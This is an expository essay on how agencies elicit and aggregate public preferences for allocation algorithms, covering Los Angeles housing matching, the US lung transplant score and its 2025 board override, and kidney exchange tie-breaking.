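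A survey can miss the reasons behind people's preferences, as a dispute in Los Angeles over two versions of the matching algorithm suggests. One policymaker preferred to equalise how often racial groups received supportive housing. This person feared that the alternative, equalising how often groups left homelessness, would rely on records from years in which Latino and Asian people might have received too little help. Another had doubts about equalising supportive housing because not everyone needs it. One was worried about the data and the other about what clients need, and both could be right, but a vote would have made their values look opposed. A conversation between them might have led to a third version.

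Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want stakeholders to negotiate the standards that an AI system follows in its particular role. The system's designers should be able to justify those standards to each stakeholder on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This is a form of contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed as an alternative to adding up benefits. It allows some stakeholders to have more influence than others. Copyright holders could have a veto over a language model writing copyrighted stories, even if most users would enjoy them. When people judge which content is harmful, the judgments of those it harms could count for more, partly because they tend to know more about it.

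Vetoes suit copyright better than housing. When an author refuses permission, everyone else can read something different, but if every applicant could veto an allocation that passed her over, the flat would stay empty.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond to the obvious worry that people will not agree. They reply that a system can follow the norms people would agree on, that principles are easier to agree on than a single scale for ranking every outcome, and that where a system barely affects outsiders, each group can use its own system. They accept that disagreement is more dangerous when one party's system places large burdens on others. Scarce housing is such a case, because giving a flat to one person denies it to everyone else, and the groups cannot each run their own allocation. If designers work out what people would agree to, they also regain much of the power that negotiation was meant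 to take from them.

### How much say participants get

Most work described as participatory falls well short of negotiation. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the largest review of such work cited here, reviews 80 research papers and draws on interviews with 12 people who had written some of them.

| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let participants shape the user interface | 80 |
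| Had project leaders choose the participants | 74 |
| Collected preferences or values, for example by survey or interview | 68 |
| Involved participants in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Took input on the type of model, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Involved community members throughout | 3 |
| Let participants rule out using AI | 0 |

Of the 68 projects that collected preferences or values, 57 consulted people only once. None of the 80 projects involved people in early discussions of how the participation should work. By comparison, participants in the Pittsburgh food project had an unusual amount of influence, because they trained their own models and set each group's share of the votes.

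The zero in the last row may partly reflect the search method. Delgado and colleagues looked for papers about designing AI systems, so they would probably have missed a project that stopped because residents rejected the idea. That does not explain the rest of the table, where nine projects in ten took no input on the model, objective or thresholds, even though those choices largely determine who benefits.

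The researchers often wanted to do more, but told Delgado and colleagues they were limited by short deadlines, company targets, funding that ran out and laws that barred some groups, such as children, from taking part. One said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Another, who had worked on social welfare, regretted starting with people who were easy to reach and leaving out those the system was supposed to benefit.

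Two hours of consultation can be worse than none if an agency uses it to claim public support. In *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) note that there is little evidence yet that participatory design leads to responsible AI. They also describe studies in which researchers used comic strips and other prompts to start discussion early, and residents asked whether the technical problem was the right one to solve. These studies suggest that people will question a system's purpose if given the chance.

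### What a housing model left out

The interviews in Los Angeles show how much an open conversation can uncover. The 13 policymakers told Johnston and colleagues about many things that the matching algorithm did not take into account:

- Funders reserve some units for people of a certain age or with a certain diagnosis, and clients need the right documents. One policymaker doubted that the city had all this information on its system.
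- Homes of the same type differ. Some older supportive units are in areas with fewer services, and some rent subsidies last longer than others.
- The records may show that someone has a disability without saying which. A man with a prosthetic leg and a man with schizophrenia need very different support.
- Clients can refuse an offer, and some need a period in temporary housing before they are ready for a flat. A 19-year-old may not want to stay in the same place for life.
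- The county divides its housing among eight areas, some of which build none. Staff sometimes have to beg other areas for units.

Better records and a more detailed model could handle many of these. Others concern what the system is for. The algorithm counts exits from homelessness, but one policymaker said that staff tick a box when they house someone and that there is little data on whether the placement was any good. People could not have weighted placement quality in a survey that listed only recorded outcomes.

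By the end of their interviews, 12 of the 13 policymakers thought AI could improve matching in some way, though most wanted people to stay involved in the decisions. The remaining policymaker opposed using AI both before and after the interview, because matching someone with a home was "supposed to be a human connection". A questionnaire about the algorithm's weights would not have recorded that objection.

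However, these interviews were not deliberation, because each policymaker spoke alone with a researcher and the algorithm already existed. Only two of the 13 policymakers had been homeless.

### Collective input from the start

Bachmann and colleagues would have asked the question about human connection first. They argue that the people affected should have a say in every consequential choice, starting with whether to build the system at all. The later choices include the data, labels, type of model and objective, whether to deploy the system, and the rules it follows in use. They want a fresh decision whenever someone uses the system for a new purpose. How much each group counts at each stage should also be decided democratically, perhaps by a council of citizens with expert advisers.

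Stakeholders could give conditional permission to build a system, agreeing in advance on tests it must pass before anyone uses it. Bachmann and colleagues suggest voting methods for choosing the tests and the pass marks. For numerical limits, they recommend procedures based on the median. Suppose five stakeholders are asked how large a gap in housing rates between racial groups they would tolerate, and they answer 2, 3, 5, 10 and 40 percentage points. The mean is 12 and the median is 5. If the last person had answered 90 to get her way, the mean would have risen to 22, but the median would still be 5.

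This method works well for limits on which reasonable people differ, but it would protect rights badly, because if three of the five were happy to exclude a minority, the median would exclude it too. Bachmann and colleagues say they do not want to reduce democracy to aggregation, and they expect some votes to need deliberation first. But their paper proposes a framework and does not report a trial of it. Few projects in the review consulted anyone more than once, so asking for informed input at seven or eight stages is ambitious. An agency with little money might do better to concentrate its consultation on whether to build the system and what its objective should be, where a mistake would be hardest to correct later.

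### Which objections survive a better procedure

Defenders of aggregation can reply that an agency should impose its constraints first and optimise afterwards. In Chen and Hooker's formula, the agency could define "feasible" allocations to exclude unlawful ones. That deals with a rule like the one in Texas, but not with residents who give a heavy weight to years spent in the district because the district used to keep black tenants out. The agency would have to check the results as well as the criteria, and decide how large a racial gap to allow.

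The argument from rights therefore still justifies limits on every method, including one in which officials write the score themselves. It doesn't provide an objective, because the city may still have 500 eligible applicants for one flat after excluding everything unlawful.

The argument about deprivation still applies to any system that adds up how satisfied people say they would be. It is weaker against asking people what is fair, since Rosa might accept a hostel bed for herself and still believe that people who have slept outside for ten years should come first. Even then, the agency has to watch for judgements based on prejudice. Robertson and Salehi still conclude that preferences are a useful signal, especially where the people consulted have fairly equal power and resources.

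Another reply is that deliberation can come before the survey. In San Francisco, families could discuss which features of a school should count before saying how much each matters to them. Evidence can inform such discussions. In 2014 a doctoral student showed the district's decision-makers simulations of a proposal to give local children priority over children from underserved neighbourhoods. The simulations suggested that the proposal would hold back progress towards equal access, and the decision-makers rejected it.

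Having participants deliberate before they state their preferences answers much of the complaint that surveys record uninformed opinions, provided that participants can still change the questions. But the final count is still not a reason for the choice. If 60 people out of 100 still favour urgency after a weekend of discussion, someone who has waited nine years deserves to hear why urgency should come first, and "60 people said so" is only part of an answer. The city can explain this by publishing the arguments along with the weights, which costs very little.

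The strongest reply is that a body that refuses to aggregate preferences still has to allocate. While a council argues about need and waiting time, flats fall vacant and staff give them to someone, usually under the old rules. An analyst could later estimate from those decisions how much each factor counted, as UNOS did with its match runs. The decisions may be too inconsistent to fit any single set of weights, and the council could hold a lottery instead. But it cannot avoid favouring some applicants over others, and its choices will be harder to challenge if nobody has written the trade-offs down.

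This refutes the idea that deliberation could replace weights. It doesn't show that the weights should be the average of what people want, because a council could choose weights through deliberation and defend them in public. It also doesn't refute Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' central claim. If preferences are evidence rather than the target, the agency has to check the objective it learned against what happens to people, such as whether tenants still have their homes two years later and find them suitable. One of the Los Angeles policymakers doubted that anyone was tracking this.

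## Who is consulted, how much each group counts and who may overrule them

In November 2025 the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) went against its lung committee's advice and changed the lung score that the network had introduced in 2023. The continuing dispute is about whose answers should shape the weights, how much each group should count and who may set the result aside.

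### What nearly 200 people said about lungs

In August and September 2020, the OPTN asked the transplant community to compare six criteria for ranking lung candidates, and UNOS used AHP to turn the comparisons into weights. Four were medical urgency, survival after transplant, being under 18, and having donated an organ while alive. The fifth, candidate biology, covered blood types, heights and antibodies that make a match hard to find. The sixth, placement efficiency, reflected how cheaply and easily an organ can reach the candidate, which depends mostly on distance.

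According to the OPTN's minutes for 15 October 2020, nearly 200 people took part. Transplant hospital professionals made up 44% of them and patients 31%. Another 9% worked for organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors and offer them to hospitals. The rest were other professionals (7%), members of the general public or "other" (5%) and staff of tissue-matching laboratories (4%). Two-thirds of the 57 "patients" had received a transplant or were related to someone who had. Only 17%, or about ten people, were waiting for an organ or had a relative who was. Many of the 57 lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged patients to respond.

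UNOS staff told the committee that this was not an opinion poll, so informed answers mattered more than a large sample. That is a good defence of the exercise as a way to collect reasons, but a poor one for treating its percentages as the community's view. On the biggest question, though, the sample probably made little difference. UNOS compared the answers with the weights it had estimated from past match runs, and the OPTN's minutes for 21 October 2020 translate them into nautical miles:

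| | Old policy | Committee's answers | Community's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on placement efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Weight on being under 18 | 4% | 26% | 22% |
| Miles worth as much as one day less of expected survival on the waiting list | 1.2 | 47 | 27.2 |
| Miles worth as much as one more day of expected survival after transplant | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.5 |

Under the old policy, a candidate with 100 days to live who was just over a mile closer to the donor would get the lungs ahead of one with 99 days. Neither the committee nor the community, which were different sets of people, wanted a trade-off like that.

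The groups disagreed more about other criteria. Staff of procurement organisations ranked prior living donors first, perhaps because kidney policy already gave such donors priority. They also cared more about placement efficiency than the other groups did. Most other groups ranked children and survival after transplant near the top.

The sharpest difference was between the committee and everyone else. The old lung score gave two-thirds of its weight to urgency and one-third to survival after transplant. When UNOS compared just these two criteria, every community group gave survival at least 44% of the weight, and several gave it about half, while the committee gave it 25%.

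### From the answers to the 2023 weights

UNOS staff encouraged committee members to argue against their own preferences before answering again. One member found the mileage figures "unsettling" and would have answered differently after seeing them. Another said some patients found the exercise stressful because they felt they were playing God.

The discussion suggested that the committee and the community had partly answered different questions. The exercise defined survival as living for one year after the transplant. Committee members answered on that basis, and their chair pointed out that nearly everyone lives that long, so the measure barely distinguishes candidates. Many other participants wrote comments about longer-term survival. Committee members said they would have answered differently if asked about long-term survival.

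To see what different weights would do, Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, simulated six versions of the score on candidates from 2018 and 2019. All six gave 15% to biology, 20% to children and 5% to prior living donors. The versions differed in the weight on placement efficiency and in whether urgency counted as much as survival after transplant or twice as much. The simulation of the old rules produced 435 deaths on the waiting list over the two years, and the new versions produced these:

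| Weight on placement efficiency | Deaths if urgency and survival count equally | Deaths if urgency counts double |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 231 |
| 15% | 269 | 236 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 |

The score that took effect in March 2023 used the same weights as the version in the top left. It gave 25% to survival on the waiting list, 25% to survival after transplant, 15% to candidate biology, 25% to patient access (20% for children and 5% for prior living donors) and 10% to placement efficiency. It also measured survival after transplant over five years instead of one.

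The committee therefore moved from its own 75–25 split between urgency and survival to the equal split that several community groups had favoured. The longer measure of survival probably explains part of this move. Giving urgency twice the weight of survival would have prevented another 29 simulated deaths on the waiting list, but the equal split gave more transplants to the people likely to live longest with new lungs. The outcome for prior living donors is harder to trace to anyone's answers. In an informal poll, 10 of 15 committee members wanted to drop their priority, yet the score kept it at 5%. The committee chose the final weights after reading the survey, arguing about it and looking at simulations, rather than deriving them from the survey by formula.

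Much of what the simulations predicted seems to have happened. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, finds that the new system appears to have improved access for short candidates, women and some people with many antibodies. Candidates with blood type O remained at a disadvantage, lungs travelled further, and hospitals and procurement organisations departed from the official ranking more often.

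### The board overrules its lung committee

These departures are called allocation out of sequence. A procurement organisation is supposed to offer each organ to candidates in the order of the match run, but sometimes skips down the list, for example to place an organ before it deteriorates. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, reported that the practice had become more common for lungs since the 2023 score began. The board told the lung committee, which had been planning to help candidates with blood type O, to deal with compliance first, since a better ranking would do little good if people didn't follow it.

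HRSA said the new score had made placing lungs too complicated. According to the OPTN's minutes for 7 November 2025, the number of hospitals on each match run had risen by 50%, so procurement staff had more teams to contact and wait for. Giving more points for being close to the donor would put fewer, nearer hospitals at the top of the list. The committee's chair warned the board at that meeting that this could also increase deaths on the waiting list.

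The committee had already looked at a first set of simulations, according to the OPTN's minutes for 30 October 2025. By its 13 November meeting, according to the OPTN, UNOS's records showed that out-of-sequence lung allocation had fallen in September, though HRSA was still checking the data. On 17 November, members considered three new ways of awarding points for distance. According to the OPTN's minutes of that meeting, the option the board later chose would shorten the typical journey by about 100 miles and cut the number of hospitals among the first 25 places on a match run from 16 to 14. Simulated deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error.

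HRSA's representatives argued that the problem was urgent. They said one organ in five had been allocated out of sequence in the previous year, this had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list, and the OPTN now faced legal claims that diverted money from patients. Compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the 2023 score had changed allocation most, and less in the West, where allocation had changed little.

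Committee members doubted that changing the score would fix the problem. One calculated that the time limits for answering offers could add up to at least 11 hours for the first 20 candidates, wherever their hospitals were. Another noted that compliance had improved for two months without any change to the score. The board had already approved other measures to speed up placement, but the OPTN had not yet put them into effect. Members also feared that the change would harm children and short candidates. All 12 who voted wanted to keep the score unchanged while they collected more data.

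The vice chair then asked the committee which option it would choose if the board insisted on changing the score. Nine members chose a weight of 15% with a steeper penalty for distance, and three abstained. The board adopted this fallback. Critics often say that the committee unanimously opposed the change, which is true of changing the score at all but not of the version chosen.

On 20 November 2025 the board approved it by 30 votes to 2, as an emergency action that did not require prior public comment. The OPTN's minutes of that meeting record that out-of-sequence allocation had fallen nearly to its level before 2023. Board members worried that the improvement might last only as long as people knew they were being watched. They also discussed what the vote would mean for other organs. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), HRSA had told the OPTN to stop developing similar scores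 for other organs until it dealt with compliance. The board therefore had a reason to show progress that was unrelated to lungs.

The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026, and HRSA (2026) announced that the public could comment on them until 3 July, eight weeks later.

### Why five percentage points understates the change

The OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out the new score. Placement efficiency went from 10% to 15%, and everything else shrank in proportion, so that waiting-list survival, survival after transplant and patient access fell from 25% to 23.61% each and biology from 15% to 14.17%. These changes look small. But the board also replaced the curve that turns distance into points, and the old and new formulas give very different results for distant candidates:

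| Distance from donor to candidate's hospital (nautical miles) | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 15.00 |
| 400 | 8.43 | 12.75 |
| 1,000 | 7.18 | 3.75 |
| 2,000 | 3.85 | 2.85 |

Being 400 miles from the donor instead of 1,000 was worth 1.25 points under the 2023 score and is worth 9 under the new one. Suppose a donor's lungs would suit two adults who differ only in that one has blood type O and is 1,000 miles away, while the other has type A and is 400 miles away. Under the 2023 score, the type O candidate ranked first by about 3.4 points because she got extra points for being hard to match. Under the new score, she ranks second by about 4.6.

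The same calculation works for urgency. If the nearer candidate is expected to survive the whole year without a transplant, an otherwise identical candidate 600 miles further away now ranks above her only if his expected survival without a transplant is below about 102 days. The threshold used to be about 275 days.

This is why the 2022 simulations, which used a gentler penalty for distance, are a poor guide to the new policy. In those simulations, raising the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15%, with urgency and survival weighted equally, caused only nine more deaths over two years. It is also why the public should not judge a score by its weights alone. Each percentage is the maximum number of points a criterion can give, but the gap between two candidates depends on the difference in the points they receive.

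Cleveland Clinic's *New Analysis Finds Geographical Differences in Access to Donor Lungs, Transplants* (2026) summarises a study of the new rules' effects, published in the journal *CHEST* in May 2026. The researchers used records of 3,917 adult candidates at 61 transplant centres to estimate how many compatible donors were effectively available to each candidate, giving distant donors less weight. Under the 2023 score, centres in the West already had about 30% lower availability than those in the Midwest. The new rules lowered availability in every region and widened the gaps between regions. When the researchers re-ranked candidates on match runs, 23.9% of those previously in the top ten dropped out of it, and type O candidates lost more priority than others.

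These effects are modelled, and the drop in availability everywhere comes from counting distant donors for less. Changing the OPTN's formula does not reduce the number of donated lungs, so the drop cannot mean fewer transplants everywhere. Another candidate also replaces each one who leaves the top ten. The study gives good evidence that the change moved priority away from the West and from people who are hard to match, but it does not show how many people will die as a result. The committee's simulations found little change in the transplant rate for type O candidates. Both findings could be right, because a candidate can slip down many lists and still get lungs a little later.

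### What the objectors and a supporter argued

The medical and surgical directors of lung transplant programmes in California and Washington State asked the OPTN to revoke the change. In their comment on the OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, they cited the *CHEST* study and said the new rules more than doubled the gap between the best- and worst-placed centres. They also thought better organ preservation was already making distance less important. Their patients would lose from the change, so they were not neutral. One of them, Erika Lease, had chaired the lung committee during the 2020 exercise.

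Patients' groups objected mainly to how the board had decided. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that the board had acted without clear public communication or patient engagement. More than five months passed between the vote and the change, which weakens any defence that the board faced an emergency. At its meeting on 7 November, the board had opened a proposal on rabies in donated organs to 30 days of public comment. It could have done the same with the lung change and still been ready by May.

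The clearest argument for the change came from Neeraj Sinha, who worked at an OPTN member institution but wrote in a personal capacity, and who had criticised the change two weeks earlier. Sinha now argued that the 2023 score encouraged hospitals to list extremely sick patients and keep them alive until a transplant, because such patients ranked highest, and that giving distance more weight would weaken this incentive. Deaths on the waiting list might rise for a while, but patients might gain more years of life in total, counted from when they first fell ill. Sinha also suggested that members of an expert committee can reinforce one another's mistakes, so outsiders may sometimes be right to overrule them.

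This theory is plausible but has little evidence behind it so far. Sinha pointed to an apparent rise in the share of patients who are in hospital when they get their transplant, but that could have other causes. The board also gave a different reason. Sinha was right that shrinking the other weights in proportion keeps the ratios between them the same, but their ratios to the weight on distance changed a great deal.

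HRSA's case has a stronger basis than its critics tend to admit. If staff ignore the ranking for 15% of lungs, as HRSA said they did in 2024, then the weights people chose in 2020 have no effect on who gets those lungs. Procurement staff who skip candidates apply their own priorities, which no one elicited or approved. This supports enforcing the ranking or making it easier to follow, but nobody had shown that going from 16 hospitals to 14 would persuade staff to follow it. A representative of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses national transplant data, warned the committee that the change might make things worse, because centres would look for ways to make up for the access that their short or type O patients had lost.

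The board has not yet settled the matter. Its emergency resolution expires after 12 months, so the 2023 weights should return in May 2027 unless the board adopts, amends or replaces the change. The OPTN's agenda for 20 August 2026 included a separate policy on out-of-sequence offers, which the board planned to send for public comment in September. By 24 November, the OPTN's news page listed no final decision on lungs. It reported that on 6 November the board had appointed Abbas Ardehali, a surgeon who had signed the letter from California and Washington, to fill a vacancy.

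### Counting people or counting groups

The simplest way to combine a survey's answers is to count every participant equally, but each group's influence then depends on how many of its members took part. In 2022 the OPTN ran a similar exercise for kidneys with 431 participants, 65% of whom were transplant hospital professionals. An unweighted average gives that group almost two-thirds of the weight, although nobody decided that it should have that much.

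The alternative is to average the answers within each group first and then give every group the same weight. Suppose hospital professionals gave a criterion 30% and everybody else gave it 15%. With the kidney exercise's proportions, averaging all respondents equally would give about 25%. If hospital professionals were instead one of six equally weighted groups (the lung exercise had six categories), the result would be 17.5%. That gap of more than seven points on a 100-point score is larger than the increase in the weight on placement efficiency that caused the lung dispute.

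Weighting groups equally protects small groups but can give their members much more influence than members of larger groups. In the lung exercise, about seven people worked in tissue-matching laboratories and about 81 in transplant hospitals. If the two groups had counted equally, each laboratory worker would have had more than 11 times the influence of each hospital professional. One unusual answer can also change a small group's average substantially.

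The result then depends on how the organisers divide people into groups. In the lung exercise, patients were one of six categories, so equal weighting would have given them 17% of the result. If UNOS had counted transplant candidates, recipients, living donors and donor families as separate groups, patients would have made up four of nine groups and their share would have been 44%, even with the same answers. Someone who wanted a particular outcome could get it by splitting one category or merging two others.

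An agency can choose each group's share openly, as the participants in the Pittsburgh food project did, rather than leave it to chance. This also makes the shares easy to challenge, which is an advantage if the agency has reasons for them. But the agency should first check whether different shares would lead to a different policy. In lung allocation, the committee's 9% and the community's 10% for placement efficiency were so close, and so far from the old 81%, that almost any mixture would have led to the same reform. On urgency against survival, a mixture could give survival anywhere from 25% to about half, so the policy depended on whom the agency counted. Agencies should publish each group's answers separately so that readers can see whether the shares affect the result.

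### Who should be asked

A common principle is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In lung allocation, that includes people a survey can easily miss, such as those who are not yet ill or who live far from any transplant centre. A patient from Iowa who had a transplant in 1999 told the OPTN that her hospital was at least four hours' drive away and that she feared longer waits for people like her. The principle helps organisers check whom they have left out, but it doesn't determine how much each person should count. It also includes surgeons and procurement staff alongside patients, even though the decision affects their work and not their survival.

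A narrower principle would give the most weight to those who bear the risk. The lung exercise did badly by that standard, because only about ten of its nearly 200 participants were candidates or relatives of candidates. People who live with a disease also know things that modellers may not. The head of a network for people with Hermansky-Pudlak syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that causes bleeding and can destroy the lungs, explained in the OPTN's public comments that her members often need platelet transfusions. The transfusions can leave them with antibodies that rule out most donors. A cut in the points for antibodies therefore falls hard on them, and the director of a tissue-matching laboratory said he could find no modelling of the effect on such patients.

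But the people at risk are competing with one another, and a candidate's blood type, height and address give her a stake in the weights. If the OPTN polled only candidates, the results would favour those with the most common blood types and those in the most crowded regions. A survey of patients also leaves out those who died waiting, so most respondents are people for whom the system worked.

The lung committee is consulted for its expertise. Its members could see that one-year survival hardly distinguishes candidates and that a steeper distance penalty might hurt children, which most survey respondents could not have known. On predictions like these, the views of people who know the data should count for much more than the average answer. They have less authority on value judgements, such as whether a day of life before a transplant is worth 2.8 days after it, as the committee's first answers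 implied.

The last group to consider is the general public, who supply the organs, pay for much of the system and include everybody who might need a lung. Most of them don't know which side of a trade-off they would be on, which makes them more impartial than transplant candidates or hospitals. They would need time and good information to judge trade-offs. Only about nine of the people in the lung exercise came from the general public or "other" category.

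These principles fit different parts of the problem, so an agency can use more than one. It could ask experts what each policy would do, ask patients what the results would be like to live with and what the options leave out, and ask a random sample of informed citizens to decide the trade-offs between competing patients. For a national organ policy, this seems better than one survey that asks everybody the same questions and averages the answers. It would cost more, and the citizens could still get things wrong.

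Open comment periods are no substitute for a representative sample, because they attract the most motivated people. The Lung Transplant Foundation aimed for more than 500 submissions against the new lung policy and offered supporters a letter template that took a minute to use. Campaigns like this show a board that many people care, but copies of the same letter add no information about what the policy will do. People who don't know they would gain from the change will not write. Technical faults can also disrupt the process. The OPTN's minutes for 5 June 2026 record that a website fault had hidden all comments submitted after 22 May, and that staff began to fix it after a board member asked why no new ones had appeared.

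### When a board may set the answers aside

Someone has to be able to overrule a survey, because its answers may break the law, rest on a factual mistake or produce results that nobody foresaw. In the lung case, the committee could depart from the survey, the board could overrule the committee, and HRSA could direct the board. The OPTN's executive committee minutes for 13 February 2026 describe the November vote as a response to an HRSA directive. Procurement staff could not overrule anyone, but they could skip candidates on the list, and this set off the dispute. In 2020 they had been the group most in favour of placement efficiency.

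The board had a better claim to decide in 2025 than a few years earlier, because HRSA had made it independent of the contractor that runs the system and given it its own elections. But the OPTN's voting members elect the board, and lung candidates who lose places on a match run usually can't vote board members out.

LifeLink of Florida, a procurement organisation, seems to have taken the most sensible position. It accepted that the board has the authority to make final decisions, including those that weigh clinical advice against practical problems. But it said that a board that rejects its expert committee's recommendation should acknowledge the recommendation, explain why it is not following it, and describe how it will watch for harm. Darren Lahrman, LifeLink's executive director, made the comment and sat on the board when it voted.

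By that test, the board did some things well. Because the change expires, its supporters must win a second vote, after public comment, to keep it. Otherwise, the weights developed through years of consultation return. The OPTN also published a long list of measures it would track, including deaths and transplants by region, height and blood type. It did much less to explain why it could not wait the three to six months several committee members wanted, when out-of-sequence allocation was already falling.

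The board's reason for overruling the elicited weights also matters. If the weights are unlawful or respondents misunderstood the question, the board is correcting an error. In this case, the board objected that the weights were hard to put into practice. That can be a good reason to change them, but the change shifts priority from some patients to others, so the board should defend it to those patients as well as to the people who place organs.

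### What evidence could settle, and what it could not

Much of the dispute is about facts. If the steeper distance penalty reduces out-of-sequence allocation, the decline should be larger in regions where the penalty changed match runs most, and larger for lungs than for organs whose rules stayed the same. Comparing the months before and after May 2026 would not be enough, because the decline had begun by September 2025. In June 2026 HRSA was still building public dashboards that could show out-of-sequence allocation for each organ. Sinha's theory can also be tested, because if it is right, fewer patients should be in hospital when they receive their lungs.

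Deaths on the waiting list will be harder to interpret. The 2022 simulations predicted about 130 a year under the 2023 weights. Chance would typically move that count by about 11 up or down, so a true increase of five deaths a year could go unnoticed for a long time. HRSA's representative told the committee that useful data could arrive in about two months. That may be long enough to see whether procurement staff follow the list, but it is far too short to show that the change is safe. A rise in the number of patients who grow sicker while they wait, or whom hospitals remove from the list as too ill, may provide an earlier warning.

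Suppose the data eventually showed that the new score had cut out-of-sequence allocation by a third but caused five more deaths a year, most of them in the West. Some people would accept those deaths in exchange for a list that staff follow, because they think it is unjust to skip a patient without explanation even if someone else lives longer as a result. Others would say that no administrative gain justifies letting a woman in Seattle die because donors are more common in Ohio. More data would not persuade either side, and a new survey would only show how many people held each view. The board would still have to choose between them and decide whether the woman in Seattle should have had more say than the people who place the organs.

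## Whether to ask about cases, criteria or outcomes

The lung survey asked people how much each criterion should count. UNOS could instead have shown them two patients and asked which should get the lungs, much as the Pittsburgh project did with charities. Or it could have described two possible outcomes for the whole transplant system and asked which was better, as the heart study did. The same values can lead to different objectives depending on which question is asked.

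*Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen. A type O heart, which patients of any blood type can receive, becomes available. Patient 1, who has type AB blood, would gain slightly more from it than Patient 2, who has type O. The next heart is type A, which only Patient 1 could use. If Patient 1 gets the first heart, the second goes to waste and the total gain is 10. If Patient 2 gets the first and Patient 1 the second, the total is 19.

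Suppose a respondent wants donor hearts to add as many years of life as possible and cares about nothing else. She might answer like this:

| Question | Her answer | Objective the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| Case: who should get this type O heart? | Patient 1, who gains more | Give each heart to whoever gains most from it now |
| Criterion: how much should having type O blood count? | Nothing, because blood type has no moral importance | The same |
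| Outcome: is a total gain of 10 or 19 better? | 19 | Maximise the total, which means saving type O hearts for type O patients when that helps |

All three answers are sincere, but the first two lead to a system that wastes a heart. She could prevent this by giving type O blood some weight. But to choose the right weight, she would have to know how often hearts of each type arrive and how long each patient can wait.

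### Eight patients and one kidney

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used cases to set priorities in kidney exchange. An exchange helps patients who have a willing donor whose kidney they cannot use. If each of two patients can use the other's donor, the pairs swap. Software searches for the best set of swaps, including longer loops and chains that start with someone who donates to a stranger. Each possible transplant has a weight, which a committee often sets in an opaque and ad hoc way.

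The researchers let the public suggest the criteria by asking 100 Mechanical Turk workers to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came first, with 80 people for it and 10 against, followed by health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use (53 for, 5 against) and general health unrelated to kidney disease (44 for, 9 against). Only 18 people named having dependents, so the researchers kept the top three. The instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its total.

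Another 289 workers then compared eight imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, before diagnosis had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Every worker saw all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney.

To turn these choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient a score p and assumes that the chance of someone choosing patient i over patient j is

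P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Software found the scores that best fitted the 8,092 answers:

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, past cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, past cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, past cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
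| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, past cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The first patient's score is about four times the second's, so the model predicts that 81% of people would choose her. The scores measure how widely people agree, so a slight preference that everyone shared would produce an enormous gap between them. As Freedman and colleagues point out, the first patient's higher score does not mean that saving her is four times as important.

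The scores entered the matching algorithm only as a tie-breaker. The software first treats all patients alike and finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q. It then runs again to

maximise the total score of the matched patients, subject to at least Q transplants

The researchers limited the scores to this role because they had never asked anyone whether, for example, two patients of the most popular kind should come before three of another kind.

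In 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, the exchange matched about 61.7% of pairs with or without the scores. Every kind of patient had about the same chance of a match without the scores, but with them the exchange matched the most popular kind nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all of the change affected pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor, which are the hardest to match.

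The exact scores mattered little. The researchers replaced them with nearly equal weights in the same order, from 1 for the most popular patient down to 0.993 for the least, and the results hardly changed. Other weights in the same order also made little difference. Exact weights can still decide some ties. For example, if one solution saves the first and last patients in the table and another saves two patients of the second kind, the first solution wins by 1.003 to 0.472 with the original scores, but the second wins by 1.998 to 1.993 with the nearly equal weights. When two solutions differ by only one patient, only the order of the weights matters, and ties like the one in the example must have been too rare to affect the results much.

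Rough answers are therefore enough for designing a tie-breaker, but not for a score like the one for lungs, where the weights determine how much urgency makes up for how much distance and so can change the order.

Case questions also leave people's reasons unclear. A worker who chose the light drinker may have thought that heavy drinkers deserve a kidney less, or may have expected them to do worse after a transplant. The same problem arose with dependents in a follow-up by John Dickerson, one of the researchers, with Hosseini and colleagues. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared language models' answers to kidney cases with people's. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly agreed with the human majority on age and drinking but often not on dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer of them. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that people were thinking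 of the effects on the family, which a designer might want to count separately from anything about the patient. The models' answers also varied less than people's. About 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 6% or less for eight of the models.

### Asking people for ends and leaving the means to software

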